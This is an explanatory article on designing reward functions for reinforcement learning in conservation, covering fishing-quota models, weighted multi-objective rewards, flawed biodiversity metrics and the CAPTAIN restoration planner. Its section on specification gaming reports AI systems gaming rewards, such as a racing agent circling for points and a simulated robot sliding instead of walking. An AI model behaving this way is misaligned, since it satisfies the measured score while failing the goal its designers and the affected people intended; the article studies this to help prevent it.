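# Writing reward functions for several ecological goals at once, and keeping optimisers from gaming them

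## Reward functions, ecological decisions and specification gaming

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software improves by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total. The rule that supplies the numbers is the reward function. Researchers have proposed the method for ecological management tasks such as setting fishing quotas, siting nature reserves, planning restoration, releasing water from dams and routing ranger patrols. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) gave three reasons why it might suit conservation: it deals with choosing actions in an uncertain and changing environment, it does not need a large archive of historical data, and it can train on the ecological simulations scientists already use.

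Writing the reward is much of the difficulty. Ecological managers usually have several goals, which often conflict, and nobody measures some of them. The software works only from the numbers it receives, so anything its designers care about but leave out of those numbers doesn't affect what it learns.

### An annual fishing quota as a decision problem

Take a manager who sets one catch quota a year for a single fish stock. The state, $s_t$, is the condition of the stock at the start of year $t$, here simply its total weight, or biomass. The action, $h_t$, is the quota, and for simplicity the fleet catches all of it. The transition is the rule that carries the stock from one year to the next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses a standard textbook version, logistic growth:

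$$s_{t+1} = \max\left(0,\; s_t + r s_t\left(1 - \frac{s_t}{K}\right) - h_t + \varepsilon_t\right)$$

Here $K$ is the largest stock the habitat can support, $r$ is the growth rate of a very small stock, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the random variation between good and bad years. The survey's settings work out to $K = 10$ and $r = 0.4$, so the stock grows fastest at a biomass of 5, where it adds 1 unit a year. That 1 unit is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest annual catch the stock can replace indefinitely.

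The reward, $R(s_t, h_t)$, is in the simplest case the year's catch. A policy is a rule that gives a quota for every stock level the manager might face. The return is the reward added up over a whole run:

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, h_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a tonne landed fourteen years from now counts for slightly less than half a tonne landed today. The choice of $\gamma$ can determine whether fishing a stock to extinction yields a higher return than conserving it. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the possible sequences of good and bad years.

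These definitions can change which policy scores best. Ignoring chance and discounting, a policy that takes 1 unit every year from a starting stock of 5 leaves the stock at 5. A second policy takes 1.5 units a year, or the whole stock once less than that is left. The survey includes a short-sighted harvester of this kind for comparison. This policy lands more fish in each of the first seven years, but by the tenth it has almost emptied the sea, having landed about 11 units in all. It wins over a ten-year run, 11 to 10, but loses over twenty years, 11 to 20. The fish and the reward are the same in both cases, so the ranking changes only because the designer chose a different run length.

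Mathematicians worked out the best policy for simple models of this type decades ago, which is to allow no fishing when the stock is below a target size and to catch any excess above it. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues compared this policy with one they trained by reinforcement learning, without giving it the growth equation. Over 100 simulated runs, the trained policy's return was indistinguishable from the optimum, although it kept the stock slightly larger than necessary.

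Managers never see the state directly, so a policy has to work from an estimate of it, called an observation in the formalism. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024), in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, modelled walleye, a freshwater fish popular with anglers in Alberta. Their simulated stock has 20 age classes, but the simulated net survey returns a single biomass figure with a random error of about 10 per cent. Many small fish can weigh the same as a few large ones, so stocks that need different quotas can produce the same survey figure.

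### Rewards with one entry per goal

In the walleye study, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues optimised policies for three rewards. The first was the total weight of the catch. The second raised each year's catch to the power 0.6, which favours steady catches. Two years at 5 units each score about 5.3 in total, while one year at 10 and one at zero score about 4.0. The third counted only fish above age ten, for anglers who want trophies. The researchers also tried giving the policy the mean weight of the surveyed fish alongside the biomass. This helped under the trophy reward but made no useful difference under the other two, so the choice of reward affected which measurements were worth collecting.

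If the manager wants several of these things together, the reward becomes a vector with one entry per goal, $\mathbf{R} = (R_1, R_2, \dots, R_m)$, and the return becomes a vector too. Two policies can always be ranked or tied when each return is a single number, but when returns are vectors, each policy may score higher on a different goal. There is then no best policy to search for until somebody says how the goals compare.

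One comparison needs no such judgement. A plan Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. Three invented plans for a coastal fishery show the idea:

| Plan | Average yearly catch (tonnes) | Breeding seabird pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 2,000 |
| B | 700 | 3,500 |
| C | 650 | 3,000 |

Plan B dominates plan C because it gives more fish and more birds. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so these two form the Pareto front, the set of options in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. Choosing between them means deciding whether 200 tonnes of fish are worth 1,500 pairs of seabirds. If a training method accepts only one number, people have to make that decision in advance and build it into the formula. Otherwise, they can compute a range of plans along the front and choose among them afterwards.

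Dominance compares plans only on the goals that have an entry. If plan B uses fishing gear that ploughs up the seabed, and no entry records the state of the seabed, B still counts as dominating C.

### Proxies, specification gaming and Goodhart's law

The intended goal is what the people who commissioned a system want, whether or not it is measured. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for that goal. Survey biomass is a proxy for a healthy fish stock, and the walleye case shows one way the two can diverge. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish three easily confused specifications. The ideal specification would capture the designer's wishes completely. The design specification is the proxy the designer writes down. The revealed specification is how the system behaves in practice.

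Specification gaming, often called reward hacking, occurs when an optimiser scores highly on the stated objective but fails to achieve the intended goal. The best-known case comes from Coast Runners, a boat-racing video game. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly and, to help it learn, gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The trained boat went round in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, because this earned more reward than racing.

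The general pattern is older than machine learning. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its familiar wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. People come to trust a proxy because it tracked the goal when nobody was trying to raise it. Some of the ways an optimiser finds to raise it lie well outside those original conditions, where the link to the goal may not hold. Separate formal theory covers when a proxy can be gamed at all.

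A better optimiser can therefore make gaming worse. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) point out that a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit of a slightly wrong objective, where a weaker one would have missed it and settled for something closer to what the designer meant. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, many of them cases of gaming, and concluded that the large models now in use have not removed the problem and can aggravate it. These anecdotes show that gaming occurs in many kinds of system, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the researchers chose them for being surprising. Most also come from games, robots and software, which differ greatly from fisheries.

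### Wrong reward, wrong simulator or poor training

When a learned policy disappoints, gaming is only one of the possible explanations, and the repair depends on which of them is true.

If the reward is wrong, the policy is doing well at the wrong task, so more training will not help and may do harm. Anyone who checks more than the score can see the fault in the simulator, because the return is high while something people care about, such as the seabird population, is collapsing.

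If the simulator is wrong, a policy can look good by every measure during training and still fail in the field. In the logistic equation above, a stock grows proportionally fastest when it is nearly gone, so a policy can fish it almost to nothing and the simulated stock will still recover. Some real populations grow poorly at low numbers and would not recover as the equation predicts. A simulator can also mislead by leaving out rare events. Walleye occasionally produce a year class 10 to 30 times the normal size, which Montealegre-Mora and colleagues included in their model with a 2.5 per cent chance each year. A policy trained without those years would be fitted to the wrong population dynamics. Krakovna and colleagues count exploiting simulator errors as specification gaming too, because they treat the training environment as part of the specification. They give the example of a simulated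 robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. When repairing a system, it helps to distinguish simulator errors from reward errors, since rewriting the reward will do little to correct bad population biology.

A badly trained policy scores poorly even on its own reward in its own simulator, and comparing it with a known benchmark can reveal this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares its learners with a near-exact solution, computed on a grid of stock and harvest levels, and with a cautious fixed harvest of 0.5 units a year that involves no learning. A method that can't beat the fixed harvest has a training problem. Average scores can hide such faults, though. The quota policy of Lapeyrolerie and colleagues matched the optimum on return, but its quotas were noticeably wrong at very large stock sizes, which the simulation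 had rarely visited. The policy would therefore have had little training for a real stock that large.

These faults can also hide one another. A poorly trained optimiser may never find the loophole in a bad reward. If the project then upgrades its algorithm, behaviour that never appeared in earlier tests can emerge, even though the reward hasn't changed.

### How far ecological uses have gone

Most of the ecological work remains in simulation. *Statistical Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) uses a maturity scale from Tang and colleagues that runs from Level 0, for methods validated only in simulation, through laboratory tests, to Level 5, for methods running in a real-world product. The fishing-quota studies are at Level 0. Alberta's managers use survey indicators to set catch limits on about 30 walleye lakes, while Montealegre-Mora and colleagues have tested their learned rules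 only on simulated fish. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues also compared their policy's quotas with the historical catch of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014, a period of steep decline. The policy would have set much lower quotas for most of that time and eventually closed the fishery. This result is suggestive, but those quotas were never used, so nobody can know whether the stock would have recovered.

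CAPTAIN is the most developed tool for reserves and restoration. In this software, a simulated policymaker observes species distributions, extinction risk, land use and costs, and chooses places to protect. CAPTAIN's developers extended it to restoration in *Using artificial intelligence to optimize ecological restoration for climate and biodiversity*. More recently, *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback* by Silvestro, Goria and colleagues proposed adding the preferences of local communities to the reward. This version has not yet been tested with real communities.

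A Canadian project has used reinforcement learning to identify priority areas for conservation and restoration across the country. Sustainability in the Digital Age's *AI-driven study maps Canada’s best opportunities for conservation and restoration* (2026) describes six sets of these areas, which the researchers judged on threatened species, ecological integrity, carbon and surface water. The maps are advice to planners. The researchers acknowledge that the objective does not fully count land-conversion costs or local economic trade-offs, and that the simulated world does not yet include climate projections directly.

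There is no known case in this literature of a learned policy setting real quotas or placing real reserves, though an agency could run a trial without publishing it. It is even less certain whether any learned policy controls real water releases.

Patrol planning has advanced furthest in field use, but with software that predicts risk instead of maximising a reward over time. PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, predicts where poaching is likely in a reserve, and rangers use the predictions to decide where to walk, according to Harvard SEAS's *Outsmarting poachers* (2019). Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reported that the developers tested PAWS for several years in Uganda and Cambodia, then built it into SMART, a program already widely used by rangers. Xu (2022), in *Learning and Planning Under Uncertainty for Wildlife Conservation*, also reports tests in Belize.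 In one Cambodian sanctuary, 24 rangers recovered more than 1,000 snares in about six weeks, more than double the earlier number, according to an adviser cited in USC Viterbi Magazine's *AI is for Animals* (2019). This before-and-after figure has no comparison group, and recovered snares are only a proxy for surviving animals.

The closest thing to an ecological reward function in routine use is the procedure the United States has used since 1995 to set its duck-hunting regulations. It is much older and involves no trial-and-error learning, but it has almost every part of the formalism above. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management*, the agency works with a short list of possible regulations, several competing population models, a weight for each model and a mathematical statement of the objective. An optimisation program computes the best regulation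 for every combination of duck numbers, habitat and model weights. After each survey, the agency raises the weights of the models that predicted well and lowers the others.

According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), the objective for mid-continent mallards is the largest possible total harvest over the long term, while for scaup, a diving duck, it is 95 per cent of the maximum. For the 2025 season, counts of 6.61 million mid-continent mallards and 5.16 million ponds led to the "liberal" option, the most permissive one. In the Mississippi and Central flyways, two of the four migration routes the agency manages, the general duck regulations depend on mid-continent mallards alone. This in effect makes them a proxy for other ducks there, although pintails, scaup and black ducks have their own strategies.

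People stay involved throughout, since states choose their seasons within the federal limits. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) replaced annual federal rulemaking with a memorandum every three years, or sooner if the decision procedures require a change. The yearly harvest decisions continue with the same models and objectives.

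## Choosing measurements for ecological goals

A program can maximise the objective of the American duck regulations because people can count a harvest. Most ecological goals begin as phrases such as "a healthy reef", which neither a program nor a manager can use to rank two plans. Nicholson and Possingham (2006), in *Objectives for Multiple-Species Conservation Planning*, raised this problem with the common aim of maximising biodiversity, and proposed stating that aim in terms of extinction risk across several species. Pannell (2004), in *Thinking like an economist 3*, found similar vagueness in Australian policy documents. He preferred Victoria's vegetation policy, which aimed for a net gain in "habitat hectares", a unit based on a set method of rating vegetation quality. But such a narrow unit leaves out any frog species whose numbers don't follow the vegetation score.

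### Ends and means

People want an end for its own sake, and a means only because it helps bring about an end. Fewer extinctions is an end, while protecting more hectares is a means. In the training slides *Objectives*, McInturff, Cochrane and colleagues call ends "fundamental objectives" and add that the available choices must be able to influence them. They distinguish these from process objectives, such as maintaining public trust, which concern how people reach a decision.

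Suppose a marine park authority wants a healthy reef. Its staff can ask the people who use the reef what they want from it, and then why each answer matters. A fisher wants a no-fishing zone so that fish can breed there, which might improve the catch outside and help feed a family. Feeding the family needs no further reason, so it is the fisher's end, and the zone, the breeding fish and the catch are means to it. A biologist might stop earlier and value the fish themselves. Coral is a means for an engineer who wants the reef to break storm waves, but it could be an end for a diver.

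Sketching these chains produces a means-ends network, which *Making Decisions for Policy and Practice* lists as a tool for separating what people want from how to get it. *Setting conservation objectives with value-focused thinking* (2024) reports an evaluation with 12 conservation teams. Participants often struggled to tell means from ends, although the process brought out goals they had overlooked.

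Each goal then needs a quantity, with a place, a unit and a method of measurement. The biologist's goal might become the density of adult fish from ten named species, counted every March on the same transects. The fisher's might become household income from fishing after costs, and the engineer's might become the height of waves reaching the shore in a standard storm. If fish density and wave height already have reward terms, adding one for coral cover counts some of the same benefit twice, unless somebody values the coral for itself. A term for coral bleaching would mostly reflect sea temperature, which the park authority can't control, so much of the term's variation would be luck.

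Bocchi, in *Metrics in Biodiversity Conservation and the Value-Free Ideal*, distinguishes measures of implementation, such as the percentage of land under protection, from measures of outcome, such as the abundance of a species. A good outcome might have happened without the action taken. Pressey, Visconti and colleagues (2021), in *The mismeasure of conservation*, therefore define conservation impact as avoided loss plus promoted recovery, relative to what would have happened without protection.

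A reward for protecting forest should count standing forest across the whole region, not just inside reserves. Suppose a region has two forests of 100 hectares each, and the budget covers one reserve. One forest is remote and nobody will log it, while loggers will clear the other unless it becomes a reserve. If the reward counts only forest inside reserves, both choices score 100, and the remote forest is probably cheaper. If it counts all standing forest in the region, protecting the remote forest scores 100 and protecting the threatened one scores 200. In a simulator, the designer doesn't have to subtract the forest that would remain without a reserve, because that amount is the same for every policy and doesn't change their ranking. But the area counted has to include anywhere the loggers might go instead.

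In the field, evaluators have to estimate what would have happened without protection, usually from comparison sites. In *What is a unit of nature*, Wauchope, zu Ermgassen and colleagues reviewed schemes for biodiversity credits, which are certificates that companies can buy to fund measured improvements in nature. Few of the schemes used comparison sites, and those that did measured them only once.

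Means have the advantage of being quick and cheap to record. Some credit sellers outside the main review pay for management work instead of outcomes, partly because monitoring would use up money meant for conservation. A designer can also include means such as hectares protected and patrol hours in the state, so that the policy can respond to them, while rewarding only the ends.

### The main candidates

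No single measure covers all of these goals. The common measures fail in different ways, and an optimiser could easily raise each one without helping nature. These shortcuts follow from how the measures are defined, and most are possibilities rather than recorded cases.

| Measure | What it leaves out | Cheapest way to raise it without helping nature |
|---|---|---|
| Area protected | What lives there, whether anyone guards it, whether it was under threat | Designate remote land that nobody wants |
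| Species richness (number of species) | Which species they are, how many individuals, whether they breed | Break up habitat so that common species move in |
| Total abundance | Which species the individuals belong to | Favour one small, fast-breeding species |
| Extinction risk | Common species and the work they do in the ecosystem | Keep small populations alive behind fences |
| Evolutionary diversity (total branch length on the species' family tree) | Population sizes, and species with many close relatives | Keep a token population from each old lineage |
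| Functional diversity (range of traits such as diet and body size) | Which species carry the traits | Introduce a foreign species with unusual traits |
| Carbon stored | Almost all animals, and habitats that store little | Plant one fast-growing tree species, even on natural grassland |
| Yield | Everything nobody harvests | Harvest faster than the stock regrows |
| Income | Anything without a price, and who receives the money | Switch to whatever sells for most |

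Protected area is a popular measure because it is easy to check on a map. Mongabay's *Scientists urge overhaul of the world's parks to protect biodiversity* (2019) describes "paper parks", which have legal protection but lack the resources to keep out poachers or stop farmland from spreading. A hectare in one of these parks counts as much towards percentage targets as a hectare in a well-run reserve. Governments also tend to place reserves on land with little economic value, as Bocchi notes, so a high national percentage can leave whole habitats unprotected. Rewarding a learning system only for protected area, as in one CAPTAIN experiment, likewise gives it no incentive to avoid such land.

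Wauchope and colleagues found that all but one of the biodiversity credit schemes they reviewed sold credits by the hectare, although such credits are meant to pay for measured outcomes. Under one method, a 10 per cent rise in a site's biodiversity index earns 10 credits per hectare, so 100 hectares of mangrove and 100 hectares of meadow would each earn 1,000 credits for that rise, whatever species they hold. Other schemes pay if a site passes a single test, such as having had no deforestation. A forest that hunters have emptied of large animals could still pass. Some sellers charge more for credits from important places, but they still treat all hectares within a price tier as equal.

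Species richness takes more fieldwork to measure than area but is also easy to explain. *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation* (Fletcher, Green and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is nearly always the wrong main measure, and it was misleading in two of the paper's cases. The first is an abandoned farm in north-east England, where the goal was to restore woodland. Over 33 years, woodland birds increased in both species and numbers, but total richness fell because farmland birds left as the scrub grew. Rewarding a policy for total richness would have favoured stopping the woodland from returning.

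The second case concerns how to grow a fixed amount of food in south-western Ghana. Farmers could spread low-yield farming across the whole region, or farm part of it intensively and leave the rest as forest. Species richness on farmland points to the first plan, which is worse for birds provided that farmers do leave the spared land as forest. Surveys of 25 one-kilometre squares found more bird species where yields were lower, but 48 per cent of the species do best when farming takes up as little land as possible, and these include most of the region's threatened and endemic birds. When researchers modelled populations for the whole region, low-yield farming left almost half of all species with less than half the numbers expected without farming, while high-yield farming with spared forest left no species that low.

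Both studies are of birds, and Fletcher and colleagues chose them to support an argument, so they don't prove that richness is a misleading measure everywhere. But the weakness is general, because a richness count records only whether a species is present, and a dying population adds as much to it as a thriving one. On wildlife-friendly farms in Costa Rica, for example, richness can be high even though species are often less likely to breed there than in nearby protected areas.

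Abundance bears more directly on whether a species survives, provided it is measured separately for each species. Fletcher and colleagues recommend reporting each species' abundance, either on its own or relative to a reference such as undisturbed habitat, and warn against combining all species into one total. They are also doubtful about functional diversity because earlier work found that trait-based measures track species' trends poorly.

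Of the ecological measures, extinction risk is the closest to a goal that most people share. Fletcher and colleagues point to two recent versions, STAR and LIFE, which estimate risk for each species and can then summarise it across land vertebrates, so planners can compare restoration projects or changes in land use. CAPTAIN's restoration version also includes an extinction-risk term. But nobody can observe a probability of extinction. It comes from a model, so the model's errors carry over into the reward, and species that nobody has assessed add nothing to it.

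Carbon has the advantage of an agreed unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide. Wauchope and colleagues point out that forest carbon credits have still been heavily criticised for paying for gains that would have happened anyway. Yield and income are often ends in themselves for the people who depend on them, so they belong in the reward as separate terms, but they are poor proxies for the state of nature. Income from a fishery can rise while the stock falls, because scarce fish sell for more.

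### Faults that come from a measure's form

Some faults in a measure depend more on how it is calculated than on what it records, so the same fault can appear in a bird index, a carbon account or a fish survey.

**Totals** let one species make up for another. Suppose a common species rises from 1,000 to 1,300 individuals while a rare one falls from 50 to 5. The total goes up by 24 per cent, and the rare species is nearly gone. A geometric mean of each species' change is harder to fool:

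$$I = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{N_{i,t}}{N_{i,0}}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $N_{i,t}$ is the number of individuals of species $i$ at time $t$, and $n$ is the number of species. In the example, $I = \sqrt{1.3 \times 0.1} \approx 0.36$, a fall of 64 per cent. But the index stays at exactly 1 if one species doubles while another halves. It also drops to zero as soon as any species disappears, and then stays there whatever happens to the others. Designers who use it need a rule for zeros, and should also report each species' figure.

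Richness is a different kind of total, a count of the species present, and it rises more easily than it falls. A single stray individual of a new species raises the count, but the count drops only when a resident species has lost every individual. Fletcher and colleagues cite simulation and survey work on this bias, and suggest that it helps explain why local richness can look stable while most species are declining.

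**Ratios** rise when the denominator falls. A country that protects 200 of its 1,000 square kilometres of forest has protected 20 per cent. If loggers then clear 500 square kilometres outside the reserves, the figure rises to 40 per cent. Using the forest area from a fixed year as the denominator closes this loophole.

A fixed denominator can still distort the score if someone with an interest in the result chooses it. Most credit schemes that combine several measures divide each one by a target value, an estimate of what a pristine site would have. With a target of 30 species, a rise from 15 to 18 moves the score from 0.5 to 0.6. With a target of 20, the same rise moves it from 0.75 to 0.9, a 50% larger gain. Wauchope and colleagues warn that project operators could pick low targets for this reason. There is often no obviously correct target to check theirs against, because ecosystems change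 naturally and the climate is shifting.

**Thresholds** heavily reward the last step up to the line and give no reward for improvement beyond it. A policy that must get populations above 100 animals will spend its money on those at 90, ignore those at 20, and stop at 101. Thresholds can also permit losses. Some conservation credits allow a site's index to fall by up to 10 per cent before payment stops, and where the payment is flat within that range, a landowner can let the index fall by 9 per cent and still receive full payment. A threshold sometimes has a good biological basis, since a population below a certain size may face a much higher risk of extinction, but biologists rarely know that size exactly enough to justify a sharp change in reward at one value.

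**Survey counts** depend on how hard people looked as well as what was there. More hours in the field will usually find more species, even if nothing has changed, and surveys along roads or forest edges pick up visitors from neighbouring habitats. Statisticians can correct for some of this. Rarefaction estimates how many species each survey would have found if it had counted the same number of individuals. Other models estimate how often observers miss a species, but they fill gaps in the data on rare species with data from common ones. Fletcher and colleagues note that specialists therefore often advise leaving rare species out of such estimates, but those are the species that most need attention.

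Random variation is a problem even when effort stays constant. Butterfly numbers, for instance, swing so much from year to year that a real trend shows only in a long series. Wauchope and colleagues call paying for short-term changes in such measures "commodifying noise". If a scheme paid for any rise since the last survey and took nothing back after a fall, a site whose index wandered between 0.50 and 0.55 would keep earning money without improving.

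The same problem arises in a simulator if the reward uses simulated survey results. If the policy also controls the surveys, it can raise its return by surveying richer places or searching harder. The designer can avoid this during training by calculating the reward from the true simulated populations while showing the policy only the survey results, but this isn't possible in the field.

### Who decides what counts

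All of these choices affect people as well as ecosystems. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) argues that whoever chooses the states, actions and rewards has a form of power over the result, which it calls "world-making". The states determine what information the policy can use, the actions limit what it can recommend, and the rewards determine which recommendations count as good.

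Chapman and colleagues use a fishery as an example. If the state is the size of one fish stock, the policy can't respond to anything else in the ecosystem. If the only action is setting an annual quota, the policy can't include closing particular areas at particular times, although closures might affect different fishers from a quota cut. A public servant may still set the final quota, but whoever built the system determines the options. Chapman and colleagues worry especially about private companies with a financial interest in the result, whose software might be closed to inspection.

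Bocchi makes a similar argument about measurements. Conservation scientists often treat figures such as species abundance or area protected as neutral facts, and human well-being as a matter for politicians. In her view, this division rests on three assumptions: that people are separate from nature, that a landscape without people is the ideal, and that cultural diversity is not part of biodiversity. She cites evidence against the first. The tree species that now dominate parts of the Amazon, for example, owe much to people who domesticated plants there before Europeans arrived.

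Her main case is a dispute over a world map of restoration priorities, which Strassburg and colleagues computed from extinctions avoided, climate benefit and cost. Many of the high-priority areas overlap with Indigenous land. Fleischman and colleagues objected that the map left out the rights and well-being of the people living there. Strassburg's team replied that everyone can agree on the direction of their three variables, since avoiding extinctions is good and high costs are bad, whereas social factors depend on local context and would be arbitrary on a global map. They also said that nobody should act on the map without weighing social and ethical trade-offs.

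This answer reflects a real difficulty, since a global planner has no consistent data on land rights or local wishes, but it doesn't show that the map is neutral. Leaving a goal out of an objective gives it a weight of zero, which is as much a decision as any other weight. Bocchi also claims that conventional metrics help to justify evicting people from reserves, which is harder to establish. She traces the model of reserves without people to Yellowstone in 1872, long before modern conservation metrics. The metrics therefore can't have started the practice, though they may have made it easier to defend.

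One reply to both arguments is that any management rule has the same effect. A committee that sets quotas by discussion also decides which fish and which fishers matter, and it may never write its priorities down. People who write a reward function have to state their priorities in a form that outsiders can read, test and dispute. Fleischman's team could object so precisely because the map's three criteria were public. Chapman and colleagues agree that these issues aren't specific to reinforcement learning and that people with decision-making power already choose whose interests count. But they maintain that reinforcement learning passes some of that power to software developers, and that finding out why a trained policy chose a particular action is harder than examining a simpler model.

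The reply therefore holds for the reward only if it is public, and even then a reader can't tell from the formula what the simulator leaves out or which actions the designers never considered. Chapman and colleagues recommend consulting affected communities when defining the problem, using open software, documenting how developers trained and tuned the system, and settling in advance who is legally responsible if a fish stock collapses. Bocchi discusses a stricter option, under which no ecological gain could justify violating the rights of local people. A designer would have to write that as a limit on the policy, because a large enough gain in birds or carbon could always outweigh a weighted term.

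## Weighting several goals into one score

Once every goal has its own measurement, most reinforcement-learning methods still need a single number to maximise. The usual way to get one is a weighted sum, which multiplies each reward term by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$R = w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2 + \dots + w_m R_m$$

*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) points out that weighting several goals into one score is always equivalent to using an ordinary single reward, so any standard training method can use the score.

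The weights act as exchange rates between the goals. In the invented coastal fishery, plan A yields 200 tonnes more fish than plan B but 1,500 fewer breeding pairs of seabirds. If the reward gives 1 point per tonne, the plans tie when each pair adds about 0.133 points. A designer who chooses a higher weight values a breeding pair at more than 133 kilograms of fish. That rate stays the same however rare the birds become, so the last surviving pair adds no more to the score than any other. A weighted sum also cannot select some compromises on the Pareto front, whatever the weights. A weight means little without its units, because 0.133 points per pair becomes 133 if the designer counts birds in thousands of pairs.

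### The reward in CAPTAIN's restoration planner

Silvestro, Goria, Rau and colleagues set out a reward of this kind in *Using artificial intelligence to optimize ecological restoration for climate and biodiversity* (*Global Change Biology*, November 2026). The paper extends CAPTAIN, software for placing reserves that Silvestro, Goria and colleagues introduced in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (2022).

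The simulated landscape is a grid of 128 by 128 cells. Its coastline and climate are those of part of Central and South America, but its plant species are invented. Each cell has a restoration cost and a level of human disturbance between 0 and 1. Disturbance kills a fraction of each population at every step, and the survivors multiply and spread seed to other cells until they reach the limit of the habitat. At each step the policy ranks the cells and restores the top 100, which immediately removes their disturbance.

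The carbon term starts from the fraction of lost carbon that the landscape has regained:

$$f_t = \frac{C_t - C_0}{C_{\text{nat}} - C_0}, \qquad R_{C,t} = f_t - R_{C,t-1}$$

Here $C_t$ is the carbon in all cells at step $t$, $C_0$ is the carbon at the start, and $C_{\text{nat}}$ is the carbon the landscape would hold without disturbance. The previous step's reward is presumably subtracted so that each step is rewarded only for new carbon.

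The biodiversity term uses the share of each species' population that lives inside restored cells:

$$q_{s,t} = \frac{\text{individuals of species } s \text{ in restored cells}}{\text{individuals of species } s \text{ in all cells}}$$

The score weights each share by the species' current extinction risk. The weights are 1 for Least Concern, 8 for Near Threatened, 16 for Vulnerable, 32 for Endangered and 64 for Critically Endangered, each divided by their total, 121. Restoring cells that hold 30 per cent of a Critically Endangered species therefore adds 0.1587, while the same share of a Least Concern species adds 0.0025. A category with no species in it adds its full weight.

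The budget term is 1 minus the total cost of the restored cells divided by a reference budget, which the researchers describe only as "arbitrarily large". They trained five policies, each with a different set of weights on the three terms:

| Setting | Carbon | Biodiversity | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon-only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mostly carbon | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
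| Mostly biodiversity | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Biodiversity-only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The researchers trained each policy on landscapes with 250 species, then tested it on 100 new simulations with 500 species. Each simulation randomly varied where species lived, how they grew and what restoration cost. Every run lasted 30 steps, which can represent years, and restored 3,000 cells. This is about 30 per cent of the land, chosen to match the restoration target governments adopted in the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework.

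### Results in simulation and in the Atlantic Forest

Carbon gain averaged 24 per cent under the carbon-only policy and just over 11 per cent under the biodiversity-only one, with the mixed policies in between. The share of species that ended with a lower extinction risk changed much more abruptly, from 30 per cent under the carbon-only policy to between 71 and 76 per cent under each of the other four. A biodiversity weight of 0.1 therefore reduced the risk for nearly as many species as a weight of 0.5. Total costs differed by 4 to 17 per cent.

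The trained policies also did much better than simple rules, such as picking the cells with the most threatened species per unit of cost. In simulations of other regions, the broad pattern held, but changes in individual risk categories were less consistent.

The researchers then applied the carbon-only, equal and biodiversity-only settings to Brazil's Atlantic Forest, after further training on data for the region. The data covered more than 3,800 species of trees and shrubs, and each policy chose 4,800 cells, about 30 per cent of the total. Predicted carbon gains were about 70 tonnes per hectare for the carbon-only policy, 54 to 59 for the equal one and 30 to 37 for the biodiversity-only one. The carbon-only policy left 42 to 55 species absent from every restored cell, compared with 3 to 16 for the equal policy and 2 to 8 for the biodiversity-only one.

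These outcomes are predictions from the same kind of simulator that trained the policies, and many inputs were guesses. Where a species had no official risk assessment, the researchers drew a risk category at random, in proportion to how common each category was among the assessed species. They also drew growth rates and sensitivity to disturbance at random, and estimated restoration costs from travel time, elevation and crop value. They repeated the planning 30 times with new draws to see how much the draws changed the results. The selected areas overlapped by 94 per cent across runs for the carbon-only policy but by only 74 per cent for the biodiversity-only policy, which relies more on the guessed risk categories.

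*Strategic approaches to restoring ecosystems can triple conservation gains and halve costs*, by Strassburg and colleagues (2019), had already reported that planning for several goals could make restoration in the Atlantic Forest up to eight times as cost-effective. The 2026 study compares its policies with simple ranking rules, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning adds to such earlier planning methods.

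Four of the study's eight authors, including the first and last, declare in the paper that they co-founded Captain Technologies Ltd. The same four are listed as the software's licensors in Captain Project's *Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial INtelligence*, and commercial users need their permission. The study's code and data are public, so outsiders can check the results. A replication by people with no stake in the company would be more useful than another study from the same group.

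### Why a weight does not measure importance

A term's effect on the choice between two policies is its weight multiplied by the difference between their scores on that term. A term with a small weight can therefore decide the outcome if its scores vary widely, while a term's weight hardly matters if every available policy scores about the same on it.

The budget term shows this most clearly. Suppose one plan costs 100 and another costs 80. They score 0.5 and 0.6 with a reference budget of 200, but 0.990 and 0.992 with a reference budget of 10,000. With a budget weight of 0.5, the cheaper plan's advantage in the total shrinks from 0.05 to 0.001. If the carbon weight is 0.25, that advantage would offset a loss of 20 percentage points of recoverable carbon in the first case and 0.4 points in the second. CAPTAIN's reward puts half of its stated weight on cost, but without the reference budget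 we can't tell whether cost had much influence.

The results don't settle it either. The researchers attribute the similar costs of the five policies to the shared budget weight, but all five also had to restore the same number of cells, and none ran without the budget term. In the Atlantic Forest, the selected cells covered most of the range of costs, including expensive ones. A weak budget term could explain that pattern, but the expensive cells may also have been worth the money.

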